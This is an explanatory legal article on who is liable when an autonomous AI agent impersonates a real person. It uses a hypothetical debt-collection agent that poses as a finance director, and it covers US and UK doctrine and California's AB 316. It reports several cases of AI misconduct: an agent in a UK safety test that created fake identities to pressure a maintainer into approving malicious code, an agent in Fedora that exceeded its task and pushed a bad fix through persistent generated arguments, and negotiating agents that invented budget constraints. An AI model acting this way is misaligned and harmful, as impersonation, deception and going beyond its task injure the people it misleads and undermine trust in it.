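# Who bears legal liability when an autonomous AI agent impersonates a real person

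## What counts as impersonation by an AI agent, and who might be liable?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools such as email or a web browser. Unlike a chatbot, which produces text, an agent can open accounts, send messages and place orders, and the steps it takes are not programmed in advance. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a brief on liability from the European think tank Interface, lists scam calls and mistaken purchases among the likely harms.

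An AI agent can impersonate someone by sending a message under the name of a real person who doesn't know about it. It can do so without a human instructing it to, even if the message was a step towards a task that a human had set. This may harm both the person whose name it used and the person who believed the message. Neither can recover anything from the agent, which is not a legal person and owns nothing, so any compensation has to come from a human or company behind it. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* (2026) that humans create these systems and give them tasks, "and so people have to take responsibility for that." This leaves open which people are liable and under which rule.

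### Developer, deployer and user

An AI agent usually involves three parties. The developer is the organisation that trains the AI model. The deployer builds the model into a working agent, gives it tools and access, and offers or runs it. The user is the person or firm that gives the agent its task. One organisation can fill more than one role. For example, a laboratory that sells its own agent is both developer and deployer. PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* describes a process short enough for a private person to follow: take a language model, connect it to tools such as web search, and write some instructions. Anyone who does this is both deployer and user.

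Interface sorts everybody into two groups, a developer side and a user side. One reason to keep the deployer separate from the laboratory is that the deployer normally decides whether the AI agent can send email, what name it uses, and whether a human looks at the message first.

When one company gathers the data, another trains the model, and another writes the software that connects it to outside tools, an injured person may be unable to show that any single contribution led to the harm. Interface calls this the "many hands" problem. The injured person also may not know that an AI agent was involved. Interface adds that deployers often bear more than their share of the legal burden because they have less bargaining power than their suppliers.

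Impersonation by an AI agent can harm both the impersonated person, whose name, voice, likeness or account the agent used, and the deceived person, who believed the impersonation and suffered a loss. *Is This Real?* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, warns that a company may infringe a person's rights by copying their name, likeness or voice with AI, and may itself be defrauded by an outsider who uses AI to pose as one of its executives.

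### The Ortiz example

A hypothetical case makes the rules easier to test. Brook Supplies tells its debt-collection AI agent to get a customer to pay an outstanding invoice. A software firm sells the agent, which runs on a laboratory's model. Without being told to, the agent poses as Dana Ortiz, the customer's real finance director, in an email to the customer's payments clerk and approves a $40,000 payment that the customer does not owe. The clerk believes the email, and the customer pays Brook. Ortiz has to explain an approval she never gave and spends $10,000 clearing her name.

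Brook is the user, the software firm is the deployer and the laboratory is the developer. Ortiz is the impersonated person, and the customer, acting through its clerk, is the deceived person.

The customer's $40,000 is still in Brook's bank account, and Brook could send it back. Ortiz's $10,000 has gone to whoever helped her, and no one in the chain gained from it. The customer also has a contract with Brook, while Ortiz has no contract with Brook, the software firm or the laboratory.

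### Tort, negligence, strict liability and vicarious liability

A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can claim compensation from the wrongdoer, even if the two have no contract. Tort law is the natural place for Ortiz to start. Criminal law separately covers punishment by the state.

Most tort claims for accidents rest on negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. The injured person normally has to prove that the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have, and that this caused a kind of harm that such a person could have foreseen. There is no fixed list of what reasonable care requires, so courts look at industry standards, research, official guidance and existing legal duties, as Interface explains, and they expect more as knowledge of a risk grows. Ortiz would need to name something specific that one of the three companies should have done,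 such as blocking email under other people's names, and show that it would have stopped this email. The less anyone could have foreseen the AI agent's behaviour, the harder it is for her to show that a company was careless in not preventing it.

Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. Courts have traditionally reserved this rule for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, and US law applies a version of it to defective products. Interface thinks it suits situations where it is clear who should be responsible for the harm but the victim would struggle to prove negligence. Strict liability can still lead a company to take more care or give up the dangerous activity, since the company must pay for the harm however careful it was.

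Vicarious liability makes one person pay for a wrong that another person committed, because of the relationship between them. The usual example is an employer whose driver injures a pedestrian while making deliveries. The employer pays even if it chose and trained the driver well. But someone else must first have committed a wrong, and that requirement is hard to apply to software. In agency law, an agent is a person who acts for another person, the principal, and software does not become a legal agent just because the industry calls it an agent.

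Interface proposes that each party's liability should depend on how much control it has. It bases this on British law on self-driving cars, which moves responsibility away from the person in the driver's seat once the car drives itself. Interface divides AI agents into five levels of autonomy. At the lowest two, the user stays largely liable. In the middle, responsibility starts to pass to developers and integrators, and at the top, developers and providers carry most of it. The proposal is meant for courts and legislators, but no court has to follow it. It also gives no clear answer for Brook. Brook set the goal and left the means to the software, which probably puts the AI agent somewhere in the middle, where Interface says only that responsibility begins to shift.

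### Three kinds of false identity

An AI agent can mislead people in at least three ways about who is writing to them, and each raises different legal questions.

An AI agent can also invent a person. If the email to the clerk had come from a nonexistent outside auditor, the clerk might still have paid and the customer might still have a claim, but no real person would be in Ortiz's position. Businesses also commonly use invented identities. *When AI becomes 'Sally from accounts'* (Sandle, 2026) discusses AI agents with a name, a job title and a personality, which can make automation easier to use but also dangerously easy to trust. When a company picks the persona, humans make the decision to invent it.

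An AI agent can write as its own user but go beyond what the user allowed. If Brook's AI agent emailed a customer as Brook and offered a 30% discount that nobody at Brook had agreed to, the name would be correct but the offer would be unauthorized. PBS reported that a man told his AI assistant to book a gym class, and it booked him into classes several weeks further ahead than was supposed to be possible. The dispute in such cases is mostly about whether the user is bound by what the agent did.

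The AI agent can also take the identity of a third party, as it does with Ortiz. Of the three cases, only this one involves impersonating a stranger, and only this one reliably leaves the impersonated person with a complaint of her own. But someone who works for the user can also be an impersonated person, as Brook's credit manager would have been if the agent had signed as her and she had never agreed to lend her name.

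News reports often confuse invented people with stolen identities. The UK's AI Security Institute described, in AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an AI agent under test that created "fake online identities" to press a software maintainer into approving malicious code. The account does not describe the agent copying a real person. Yet Cole (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI Agents Used Fake Identities in UK Cyber Tests*, wrote of "fake profiles based on real people". Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code* uses "impersonation" in its headline, though its text describes fake identities. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* is closer to AISI's account, with "fake online personas". On Cole's version, the people whose profiles the agent copied might have claims, but on AISI's there are no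 such people, and the possible claimants are those the agent tried to deceive.

### The Fedora account

A case from May 2026 shows that even the people directly involved may be unable to tell which kind of false identity they are dealing with. Fedora is a Linux operating system that a community maintains with backing from the software company Red Hat. On 27 May, Adam Williamson of Fedora's quality assurance team wrote to a contributor, copying two of the project's public mailing lists. The contributor seemed to be using an AI agent to work through Fedora's bug reports, and Williamson found the results "kind of erratic".

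The AI agent had used the contributor's account to assign dozens of bug reports to that same account, although the contributor did not appear to maintain any of the affected software. It had closed some reports too early and dismissed others with machine-written comments, one of which recommended a difficult step that Williamson thought might cause other problems. An associated account had also sent an incorrect fix to Anaconda, the program that installs Fedora. The maintainer objected but accepted the fix after repeated generated justifications. Williamson asked the contributor to make the system "substantially less autonomous".

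Within two hours Williamson passed on a reply in which the contributor said that someone had compromised his credentials and that he was not behind the AI system. A public message under his name then repeated the claim, said he had regained his accounts, and gave the address of his official account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Williamson pointed out that this account was an hour old. The new emails also did not read like the contributor's earlier ones and had different technical headers, and Williamson suspected that a language model had written or helped to write them. He set out three possible explanations, each of which gives the parties different roles, and said he did not know which was true.

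| Williamson's explanation | Who was the user? | Whose identity did the AI agent take? |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder took over some of the contributor's credentials, and he now has control again | An unknown intruder | The contributor's |
| There was no intruder, and the contributor ran the AI agent all along | The contributor | Nobody's; it wrote as its own user |
| An intruder still controls the accounts and is sending the emails | An unknown intruder | The contributor's, and the intruder is using it in the denials as well |

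If there was an intruder, the contributor, much like Dana Ortiz, is trying to persuade colleagues that he did not do what his account did. If there was none, he is a user who supervised an AI agent too little, and the people whose time it wasted have a complaint against him. Either way, nothing on the lists suggests that the agent chose the identity itself. An intruder would have picked the account, so the case is weak evidence about unprompted impersonation. It is still good evidence of how hard it is to find the user.

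Many of the other facts are fairly settled. The contributor was a real person, and *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* (2026), from the Linux news site LWN, traced his activity in the bug tracker back to at least 2016. Williamson dated the first suspicious change to 7 April 2026 and the first reassigned bug report to 12 May, and he had seen nothing that looked "outright *malicious*". A Fedora administrator removed the account from its groups. The Anaconda team reversed the bad fix, and team member Martin Kolman then told Fedora's developer list that two of the related patches had already gone out in version 45.5. One of the GitHub accounts involved no longer exists, which makes it difficult or impossible to assemble a full record of the AI agent's actions there, according to LWN.

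Kolman also said that the author of the patches had looked to the Anaconda team like a new and eager contributor whose answers were a bit odd but plausible. This would matter to a claim for deception, because the team does not seem to have accepted the code out of trust in a colleague of ten years' standing. The false identity may therefore not have caused the harm. In the Ortiz example the causal link is clear, because the clerk paid on the finance director's word.

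Press reports differed in how certain they were about the supposed break-in. It's FOSS's *An AI Agent Infiltrated Fedora's Bug Tracker and Wreaked Havoc* treated the hijacking as fact. It argued that Fedora's policy on AI-assisted work, which holds the human contributor fully accountable, could not apply to a stolen account. That objection applies only if the account was stolen. Borisov, in *Fedora Account Compromise Raises AI Agent Supply Chain Concerns*, wrote of an "alleged compromise", and LWN's later article on login security, *Fedora*, still used "alleged". The cautious wording fits the evidence better, since the only direct support for a break-in is a set of emails whose authorship Williamson doubted.

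The argument on the developers' list resembled a negligence case, although no one framed it that way. In June, Daniel Berrangé, a Red Hat engineer, complained that Fedora still let contributors log in with only a password. GitHub had required a second login step since 2023, and PyPI, a library of Python software, since 2024. A court would look at these industry standards to decide what reasonable care required. Fedora's steering committee soon acted on a proposal from gotmax23, in *Should we require 2FA for provenpackagers?*, and made the second step compulsory for a group of packagers with unusually wide access. A quick count had found that 59 of the 114 packagers in the group had not set one up. But another contributor, Fabio Valentini, had already pointed out that the AI agent acted on the bug tracker and on GitHub, which use separate accounts. A stricter login for Fedora's own accounts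 might have stopped none of the agent's actions, and a negligence claim against the project could fail for that reason, even if its login rules were lax.

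## Does it matter legally that the agent acted on its own?

Dana Ortiz cannot sue the AI agent that used her name, because a defendant has to be a legal person. Burges Salmon's *Should AI be given legal personality?* describes legal personality as a bundle of rights and obligations, such as the ability to own property, make contracts and take part in lawsuits in one's own name. Humans and companies both have it. AI systems do not, so nobody can sue or prosecute one, according to the Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that recommends law reforms for England and Wales.

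Winning against the AI agent would not help Ortiz anyway, because the agent owns nothing. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026), a paper from Stanford's CodeX centre for legal informatics, points out that several US states allow an AI system to run a limited liability company without continuous human oversight. Even there, the legal person is the company, not the software, and Ortiz could collect only what the company owned. Some scholars want the law to make AI systems legal persons in their own right, which Gervais and Nay oppose.

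Ortiz therefore has to sue Brook, the software firm or the laboratory, and each of them can say that nobody told the AI agent to do this and that it acted on its own. A lawyer could mean several things by that. One is that the software is a separate actor responsible for its own acts, which fails because software cannot be held liable. Another is that the AI agent's decision broke the chain of causation, as a stranger's unexpected crime can when it comes between a careless act and the harm that follows. The most modest claim is that the company took reasonable care and could not have foreseen what happened.

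### California's Assembly Bill 316

California restricts the legal defense that an AI agent acted on its own. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added this restriction to the state's Civil Code as section 1714.46. Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46* (2025) gives the effective date as 1 January 2026.

Subdivision (a) defines artificial intelligence broadly, as a machine-based system with varying levels of autonomy that works out from its input what outputs to produce. The outputs must be able to affect a physical or virtual environment. An AI agent that sends emails easily fits this definition.

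Under subdivision (b), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff cannot assert as a defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff." On an ordinary reading, this covers all three companies in the Ortiz example, since the laboratory developed the model, the software firm built a system around it and Brook used that system. The wording is not limited to businesses or to one kind of claim, so it would also cover a private person who uses an AI agent to handle their own email.

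Under subdivision (c), a defendant can still raise any other affirmative defence, meaning a reason for escaping liability even if the plaintiff's story is true, and can present evidence about causation or foreseeability. It can also present evidence of the comparative fault of "any other person or entity", so that a court can divide the loss according to blame. Brook could use this to argue that the software firm was partly at fault. It probably could not use it to assign a share of the blame to the AI agent. If it could, nobody would pay Ortiz that share.

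The list in (c) closely matches an objection from industry. The trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that courts would read the bill as excluding any evidence about an AI system, even evidence relevant to causation, foreseeability or the fault of others. In June 2025, the California Senate Judiciary Committee replied in its analysis, *AB 316 (Krell)*, that defendants could still present relevant evidence. According to a later California Legislature analysis, amendments of 2 September clarified the point.

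The line between (b) and (c) is still unclear. Suppose Brook argues that the AI agent's impersonation of Ortiz was so unexpected that it broke the chain of causation. Subdivision (c) allows arguments about causation and foreseeability, but this one is very close to claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously, which (b) forbids. Another California Legislature analysis discussed AI autonomy alongside intervening causation, the rule that an independent force can break the causal chain, so legislators probably had this argument in mind. The law firm Baker McKenzie reads the statute as rejecting the idea that autonomy by itself breaks the chain of accountability. On that reading, Brook could try to show that no reasonable company would have expected the email, but could not rely merely on the fact that the agent sent it autonomously.

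AB 316 also doesn't give Ortiz a new claim. She still has to prove every element of an existing tort, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee noted. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, told the committee that it did not make a plaintiff's case any easier to prove. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026), a commentary from the law firm Jones Walker, adds that the statute does not create strict liability. If all three companies took reasonable care, a negligence claim against them fails in California just as it would have before the statute.

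The committee knew of no defendant who had won with the autonomy defence. Its one example of an attempt came from Canada.

### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that a passenger who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page on the airline's site that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price and within a week applied for the discount, which the airline refused. An employee later conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

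British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online small-claims body, decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in 2024. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including its chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this "a remarkable submission." The first quotation is Rivers's paraphrase of the airline's argument, though a BBC report quoted by the California committee attributes it to the airline.

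Rivers held that the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. Rivers found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false information that they reasonably rely on and are harmed by. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, which consisted of C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

The ruling is weak precedent. Business Law Today, an American Bar Association publication, notes that it is not a court decision, and no US court has to follow it. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. The airline never explained why it should not be liable for its chatbot and did not produce the contract terms it relied on. Rivers therefore rejected the separate-entity argument without hearing it properly argued.

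The facts were also easier than those of the Ortiz example. Air Canada's chatbot wrote under the airline's own name, on its own site, to its own customer. Brook's AI agent wrote under somebody else's name, and the clerk paid because of Ortiz's authority, not Brook's. Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care but did not name a precaution it should have taken, and a court would probably want a specific precaution if more money were at stake. Ortiz can still use Rivers's refusal to treat software as separate from the company that runs it.

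English lawyers have reached a similar view. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers and academics under the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a statement on how English private law applies to unintended harm caused by AI. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* (2026) reports its conclusion that a business cannot avoid responsibility simply because a chatbot produced the falsehood. The law firm Pinsent Masons adds that, under the statement, developers are more likely to be liable the more their systems can do without humans. On this view, autonomy can shift liability towards the developer but does not remove it. However, the statement makes a large exception for developers of general-purpose models, who will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harm further down the chain, and it does not bind any court.

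### Can an AI agent's conduct count as intentional?

Some wrongs require intent, and no human at Brook intended to impersonate anyone. Gervais and Nay argue that this is less of an obstacle than it looks, because courts have never observed intent directly. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 Virginia case, a man said he was joking when he signed a contract to sell his farm, but the court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had looked serious. Courts also convict companies of crimes, although companies have no minds. In tort law, a defendant who knew with substantial certainty that harm would follow can count as having intended it. Gervais and Nay reason that if intent is a tool for deciding who is responsible, courts can apply it to an AI agent's conduct without first deciding whether software has a mind.

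They separate three matters that people often conflate when arguing about AI. Status is about whether something is a legal person with rights, and they would not give AI systems that status. Attribution is about who the law should treat as having done something and intended it. Governance covers ways of managing risk and paying victims, such as liability rules, regulation and insurance. A court could attribute the Ortiz email to Brook without changing the AI agent's legal status.

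One objection is that attributing intent to an AI agent's conduct effectively makes the agent a legal person. Gervais and Nay reply that the AI is "the means of attribution, not its target", and that the software gains no rights while the human or company behind it still pays. They add that a finding of intent holds only for the legal rule at issue, so the same email might be intentional for a tort claim but not for a criminal charge.

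They propose five factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional. The factors give mixed results when applied to the email in Ortiz's name.

| Factor | What a court would look at | The Ortiz email |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and initiative | How far the conduct went beyond what a human directed | Strong. Brook set a goal and the AI agent chose the means |
| Goal persistence | Whether the system kept to its goal and adapted to obstacles | Strong if the AI agent turned to impersonation after ordinary reminders failed |
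| Inducement of reliance | Whether its design predictably leads people to trust it | Weak. The clerk trusted Ortiz, and nobody designed the system to resemble her |
| Opacity | Whether anyone can reconstruct why it acted as it did | Depends on the software firm's records |
| Deployment context | Whether the setting is high-risk or the people in it are vulnerable | Fairly strong, since finance is on the authors' list of high-risk fields |

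On balance, these factors favour treating the email as intentional, but Lee and colleagues caution that they are not a recognised legal test. They also leave open whose intention it was. Gervais and Nay would divide responsibility according to what each party shapes. The developer shapes the system's training and objectives, the deployer shapes its safeguards and access, and the user decides to rely on it. They don't say how much weight each of these should carry, so Brook, the software firm and the laboratory could all accept the framework and still blame one another. Fraud raises a further difficulty because it requires scienter, which means knowing that a statement is false or being indifferent to whether it is true.

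The paper also reports an experiment on uninstructed lying. Two AI agents negotiated a software licence in 100 sessions, one with the goal of keeping costs down and the other with the goal of raising revenue. Neither had a script, and they made up budget ceilings and cost constraints that were not in their instructions. The paper calls such misrepresentation a predictable by-product of giving software a goal and leaving it to find a strategy. This is modest evidence about impersonation, because a coding tool, Claude Code, built and ran most of the experiment with little human steering, and inventing a budget ceiling is an ordinary bluff, very different from using a stranger's name. Still, a deployer who knows that AI agents bluff without instruction will find it harder to call the Ortiz email a freak event.

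### The responsibility gap

In *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) doubt that existing law can handle AI agents. They argue that when a machine causes harm, tort law depends on either the user's control over the machine or the developer's ability to foresee what it will do. Someone who uses a chatbot to draft a contract controls the result and is responsible for its errors, and the maker of a diagnostic tool with one narrow purpose can foresee how it might fail. An AI agent weakens both control and foreseeability because it picks its own steps and may drift into uses that nobody planned. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called the result a responsibility gap, in which the maker could not foresee the conduct and the user could not control it.

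Courts may instead blame the nearest human, even if that person had little control. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this a moral crumple zone. Mukherjee and Chang give the example of a Tesla driver who pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter after a fatal crash while using Autopilot. At Brook, the equivalent might be the clerk who switched the AI agent on that morning.

Their best argument concerns companies that replace employees with AI agents. If a Brook employee had posed as Ortiz to collect the debt, Brook might be vicariously liable to her as the employer. But that rule requires an employee, and software cannot be one. A firm that replaced its debt collectors with AI agents could then keep the profit from the work while avoiding some of the liability for it, which Mukherjee and Chang call an enterprise responsibility gap. Gervais and Nay want courts to treat the company behind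 an AI agent much as they treat an employer. That may be sensible, but it extends the rule by analogy, and their claim that existing doctrine is already sufficient depends on courts accepting the extension.

The Law Commission considered the idea of a liability gap using the example of a household robot that injures a baby while cleaning. The robot had met every standard and had never hurt anyone in an enormous number of tests, so its makers might argue that nobody could have foreseen the injury. The Commission questions this argument because negligence requires only that the general kind of harm be foreseeable, and a machine that moves around a home could obviously hurt a child. The makers' better argument is that they took every reasonable precaution. If that is true, they breached no duty and owe no damages.

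The Ortiz case could end the same way. The UK's AI Security Institute has published an account of an AI agent that created false identities during a test, so a company would struggle to convince a court that such conduct was unimaginable. A better argument would be that the company was careful. Brook could say that it bought a reputable product and gave it a lawful task, the software firm that it tested the product for deception, and the laboratory that it trained its model not to impersonate people. If a court believed all of this, a negligence claim would fail and Ortiz would bear the $10,000 loss herself. Neither AB 316 nor *Moffatt* would help her.

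The Law Commission points out that the law already leaves some harms without a remedy, and that a gap needs filling only if it defeats the purposes of liability. That is a fair reply when nobody caused the accident, but it is less convincing in Ortiz's case, because she had no dealings with Brook and was harmed by the side effects of a system Brook ran for its own profit. On these facts, she needs a claim that does not depend on anyone having been careless.

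## What can the impersonated person sue for?

US law gives an impersonated person several claims that protect her name, face, voice or reputation. A few can succeed even against a defendant that took every reasonable precaution. Dana Ortiz needs one of these if Brook, the software firm and the laboratory were all careful. Most of the claims arise under state law, so her prospects depend partly on where she sues.

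All of these claims need a real person whom others can identify. Ortiz is easy to identify because the email gave her name and job to a clerk who worked with her. If the email had named an invented auditor, nobody would have such a claim.

Ortiz has more trouble with two other requirements. Some claims cover only commercial uses of a person's identity. Several claims require that the defendant knew of the impersonation or meant to do harm by it, and no human at any of the three companies knew about the email.

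### Appropriation of identity

Ortiz's best claim is probably appropriation of identity, which means using another person's name or likeness for one's own benefit without consent. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1977), an unofficial summary of US tort law that many courts follow, treats this as an invasion of privacy. Section 652C imposes liability on anyone who "appropriates to his own use or benefit the name or likeness of another", and it doesn't mention knowledge or intent.

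In California, the plaintiff must show that the defendant used her identity without consent and to its own advantage, and that this injured her. The advantage can be commercial "or otherwise", in the words of *Ross v. Roberts*, a 2013 appeal that the legal research company Alexi quotes. If the benefit isn't commercial, the judge must decide whether it qualifies as "some other advantage", according to the notes to the state's model jury instruction, Justia's *CACI No. 1803. Appropriation of Name or Likeness* (2003). Brook gained $40,000 from Ortiz's name, because the clerk paid on the finance director's approval.

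Sharing a name with an AI persona is not enough to sue for appropriation. Under the official commentary on section 652C, people may call themselves what they like, so long as they don't pass themselves off as the plaintiff or try to benefit from her name. If the AI agent had made up the name "Dana Ortiz" for a persona, a stranger in another city who happened to have that name would have no claim.

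California judges have also held that an innocent mistake is no defence to commercial appropriation. A state appeal court repeated this rule in *Eastwood v. Superior Court* (1983), in which the actor Clint Eastwood sued the National Enquirer. The rule goes back to a 1955 case in which a copying machine company had advertised a lawyer as a satisfied user, although he had returned the machine.

Brook could try to distinguish that case. Someone at the copier company chose to print the lawyer's name, wrongly believing he was a satisfied customer, but nobody at Brook chose to use Ortiz's name. Ortiz could reply that Brook put the AI agent to work and took the proceeds, and that a rule with no exception for an employee's honest mistake should have none for software. The older cases don't settle this because courts decided them on the assumption that a human picked the name. California's AB 316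 doesn't settle it either, since Ortiz would still have to persuade the court that the email was Brook's use of her name.

If she succeeded, she could recover compensation for her financial loss, her distress and the invasion of privacy itself. The financial loss should include the $10,000 she spent clearing her name, if the spending was reasonable.

### The right of publicity

The right of publicity is closely related to appropriation and protects the commercial value of a person's identity. *Is This Real?* warns that AI impersonation can often violate it. A violation is most likely when a company uses an AI clone of a celebrity in an advertisement, and much less likely in a case like Ortiz's.

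California Civil Code section 3344 applies to anyone who "knowingly uses another's name, voice, signature, photograph, or likeness" on goods, or to advertise or sell something, without consent. The word "knowingly" is a problem for Ortiz because no human knew about the impersonation. She would also have to argue that demanding payment counts as selling. A court might accept that if the demand were for the price of goods Brook had already sold, but the customer didn't owe this $40,000.

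A plaintiff who qualifies receives $750 or her actual losses, whichever is greater, plus any profit the defendant made from using her identity. To establish that profit, she only has to prove the defendant's gross revenue from the use, and the defendant must then prove its expenses. The court can also add punitive damages and order the defendant to stop. Since January 2026, the defendant has had two business days to comply with such an order unless it sets a different time. The loser pays the winner's legal fees, so someone with a $10,000 loss and a doubtful case might not want to risk paying Brook's lawyers.

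An AI agent can also impersonate someone without using her name, for example by making phone calls in a copy of her voice. Federal judges applying California law have allowed publicity claims over a singer who sounded like Bette Midler, a robot that brought the plaintiff to mind, and a red car associated with a racing driver, as the law professors Post and Rothman note in the Yale Law Journal. These claims rested on common law, the rules that judges have developed. Section 3344 is narrower and covers a person's actual voice but not an imitation, according to DMLP's *California Right of Publicity Law*. It is unclear how a court would classify a synthetic voice built from recordings of the real one.

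New York has no common-law right of privacy. Its highest court refused to create one in 1902, after a flour company put a young woman's portrait on its advertisements without asking her. The legislature responded the next year with what are now sections 50 and 51 of the Civil Rights Law. Section 50 makes it a misdemeanour to use a living person's name or picture for advertising or trade without written consent. Section 51 lets that person sue for damages and for an order to stop the use, and also covers voice.

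Under section 51, a plaintiff has to prove knowledge only to win exemplary damages, an extra sum meant to punish. Ortiz could therefore recover her $10,000 without proving that anyone at Brook knew about the email. She would have difficulty showing that the use was "for the purposes of trade". Although collecting a debt is part of trade in the everyday sense, New York courts read the statute narrowly, and most successful claims involve the use of someone's name or picture to sell a product.

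### False light and defamation

A person can sue for false light when a defendant has misrepresented them to the public. Under section 652E of the American Law Institute's Restatement, the false impression must be highly offensive to a reasonable person, and the defendant must have known it was false or recklessly disregarded that risk. Ortiz would lose on the publicity requirement alone, since one email to one clerk doesn't put her before the public. Some states, including New York, Texas and Florida, don't recognise the claim.

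The Fedora contributor would have a stronger claim. If an intruder really was using his accounts, the messages in his name on public mailing lists probably count as publicity, and the intruder knew they were false. But he would first have to find the intruder.

Defamation law protects a person's reputation. Ortiz would have to prove that the defendant made a false statement about her to at least one other person, that it lowered her standing, and in many cases that it caused her a loss. A politician or celebrity must also prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Most states require a private person like Ortiz to prove only negligence, so she would again have to identify something that one of the companies should have done differently.

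It is also unclear whether the email was defamatory. Finance directors routinely approve payments, so Ortiz would have to argue that the email made her look incompetent or dishonest by saying she had decided to pay $40,000 that her company didn't owe. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), the US Supreme Court accepted that falsely attributing words to someone can defame them. But the email looked harmless until her colleagues learned that the debt wasn't real. When a statement is damaging only in light of outside facts, courts often require proof of a specific financial loss.

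AI developers have faced defamation claims over what their models write. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia judge rejected a radio host's claim over a ChatGPT answer that falsely accused him of embezzlement. OpenAI had warned users that the chatbot made mistakes, and the journalist who received the answer didn't believe it. Ortiz's case is stronger on both points, because the clerk got no warning and did believe the email. The laboratory could argue that it published nothing to the clerk, and might also rely on Section 230, the federal immunity for online services.

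### False endorsement and online impersonation

False endorsement is a federal claim under section 43(a) of the Lanham Act, the main US trademark statute. It applies when a business's use of a name is likely to confuse people about whether someone sponsors or approves its goods, services or commercial activities. The plaintiff doesn't have to prove intent, and she can seek damages, the defendant's profits and an injunction. The claim could apply when an AI agent invents a testimonial from a well-known athlete. But courts generally expect the plaintiff to have a commercial interest in her identity, and Ortiz doesn't sell anything under her name.

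Some states also have criminal laws against online impersonation. California's dates from the California Legislature's *SB 1411* (2010), and the conduct it describes closely matches the Ortiz email. The California Penal Code's *Section 528.5* (2021) applies to anyone who "knowingly and without consent credibly impersonates another actual person" online in order to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud someone. An impersonation is credible if another person reasonably believed it or would have. The words "another actual person" exclude invented identities.

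The maximum penalty is a $1,000 fine and a year in county jail. FindLaw's *California Code, Penal Code* shows that anyone who suffers a loss from the offence can also sue the violator for compensation and an injunction. Ortiz and the customer could both sue under this provision, and the customer may also have a fraud claim.

However, the violator must be a person who acted knowingly and for a harmful purpose, and none of the people involved did. Gervais and Nay's approach would let a court infer the knowledge and purpose from the AI agent's conduct and attribute them to Brook, but that would be a bold step under a criminal statute.

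If Ortiz complained to Brook about the email, but Brook left the AI agent running and it signed as her again, Brook could no longer say that it knew nothing. Ortiz would still have to prove a harmful purpose, but a company that keeps collecting money through an impersonation it knows about may find it hard to deny that it intended to defraud. Impersonated people therefore have a good reason to complain quickly and in writing.

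### Laws on digital replicas

Legislators have begun to write laws about AI copies of people. Tennessee's Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security (ELVIS) Act took effect in July 2024. Musicians who feared voice cloning were among its main supporters, but it protects everyone's name, photograph, voice and likeness. Its definition of voice includes simulations.

The Act protects a person's voice more than her name. It prohibits knowingly using a person's name, voice or likeness for advertising or solicitation. It also prohibits making a person's voice or likeness available to the public while knowing that she hasn't authorised this. The email to the clerk contained Ortiz's name but not her voice or likeness, so she would have to rely on the rule on names and again prove knowledge and a commercial use.

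The ELVIS Act also makes a company liable for distributing software whose primary purpose or function is to produce someone's photograph, voice or likeness without authorisation. This might apply to a website that sells clones of singers' voices. It almost certainly doesn't apply to the laboratory's general-purpose model or the software firm's debt-collection product, because both have other primary purposes.

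The NO FAKES Act would create a federal right of this kind, but it is still a bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June 2026, when the House committee had not yet taken up its own version (Donaldson, *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*, 2026). Senator Marsha Blackburn tried to pass it on the Senate floor on 30 September, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it (Raw Story, *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*, 2026). The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. If it did pass, the ELVIS Act would remain in force, because the bill preserves claims that existed under state law on 2 January 2025.

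The committee's text of the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) defines a digital replica as a computer-generated, "highly realistic electronic representation" of a person's voice or visual likeness. It can be a recording, an image, an audiovisual work or a transmission. An email may be a transmission, but a typed name is neither a voice nor a visual likeness, so the bill does not cover an impersonation that consists only of text.

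Even a cloned voice might not be enough to support a claim. *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, quotes her as saying that AI should not give scammers "a free pass" to exploit people's voices. But the bill covers replicas that someone displays, transmits or otherwise makes available to the public, and a phone call to one clerk may not count as public. A defendant such as Brook must also have known that the replica was unauthorised, or have wilfully avoided finding out. It can escape liability by removing the replica as soon as is feasible after learning of it.

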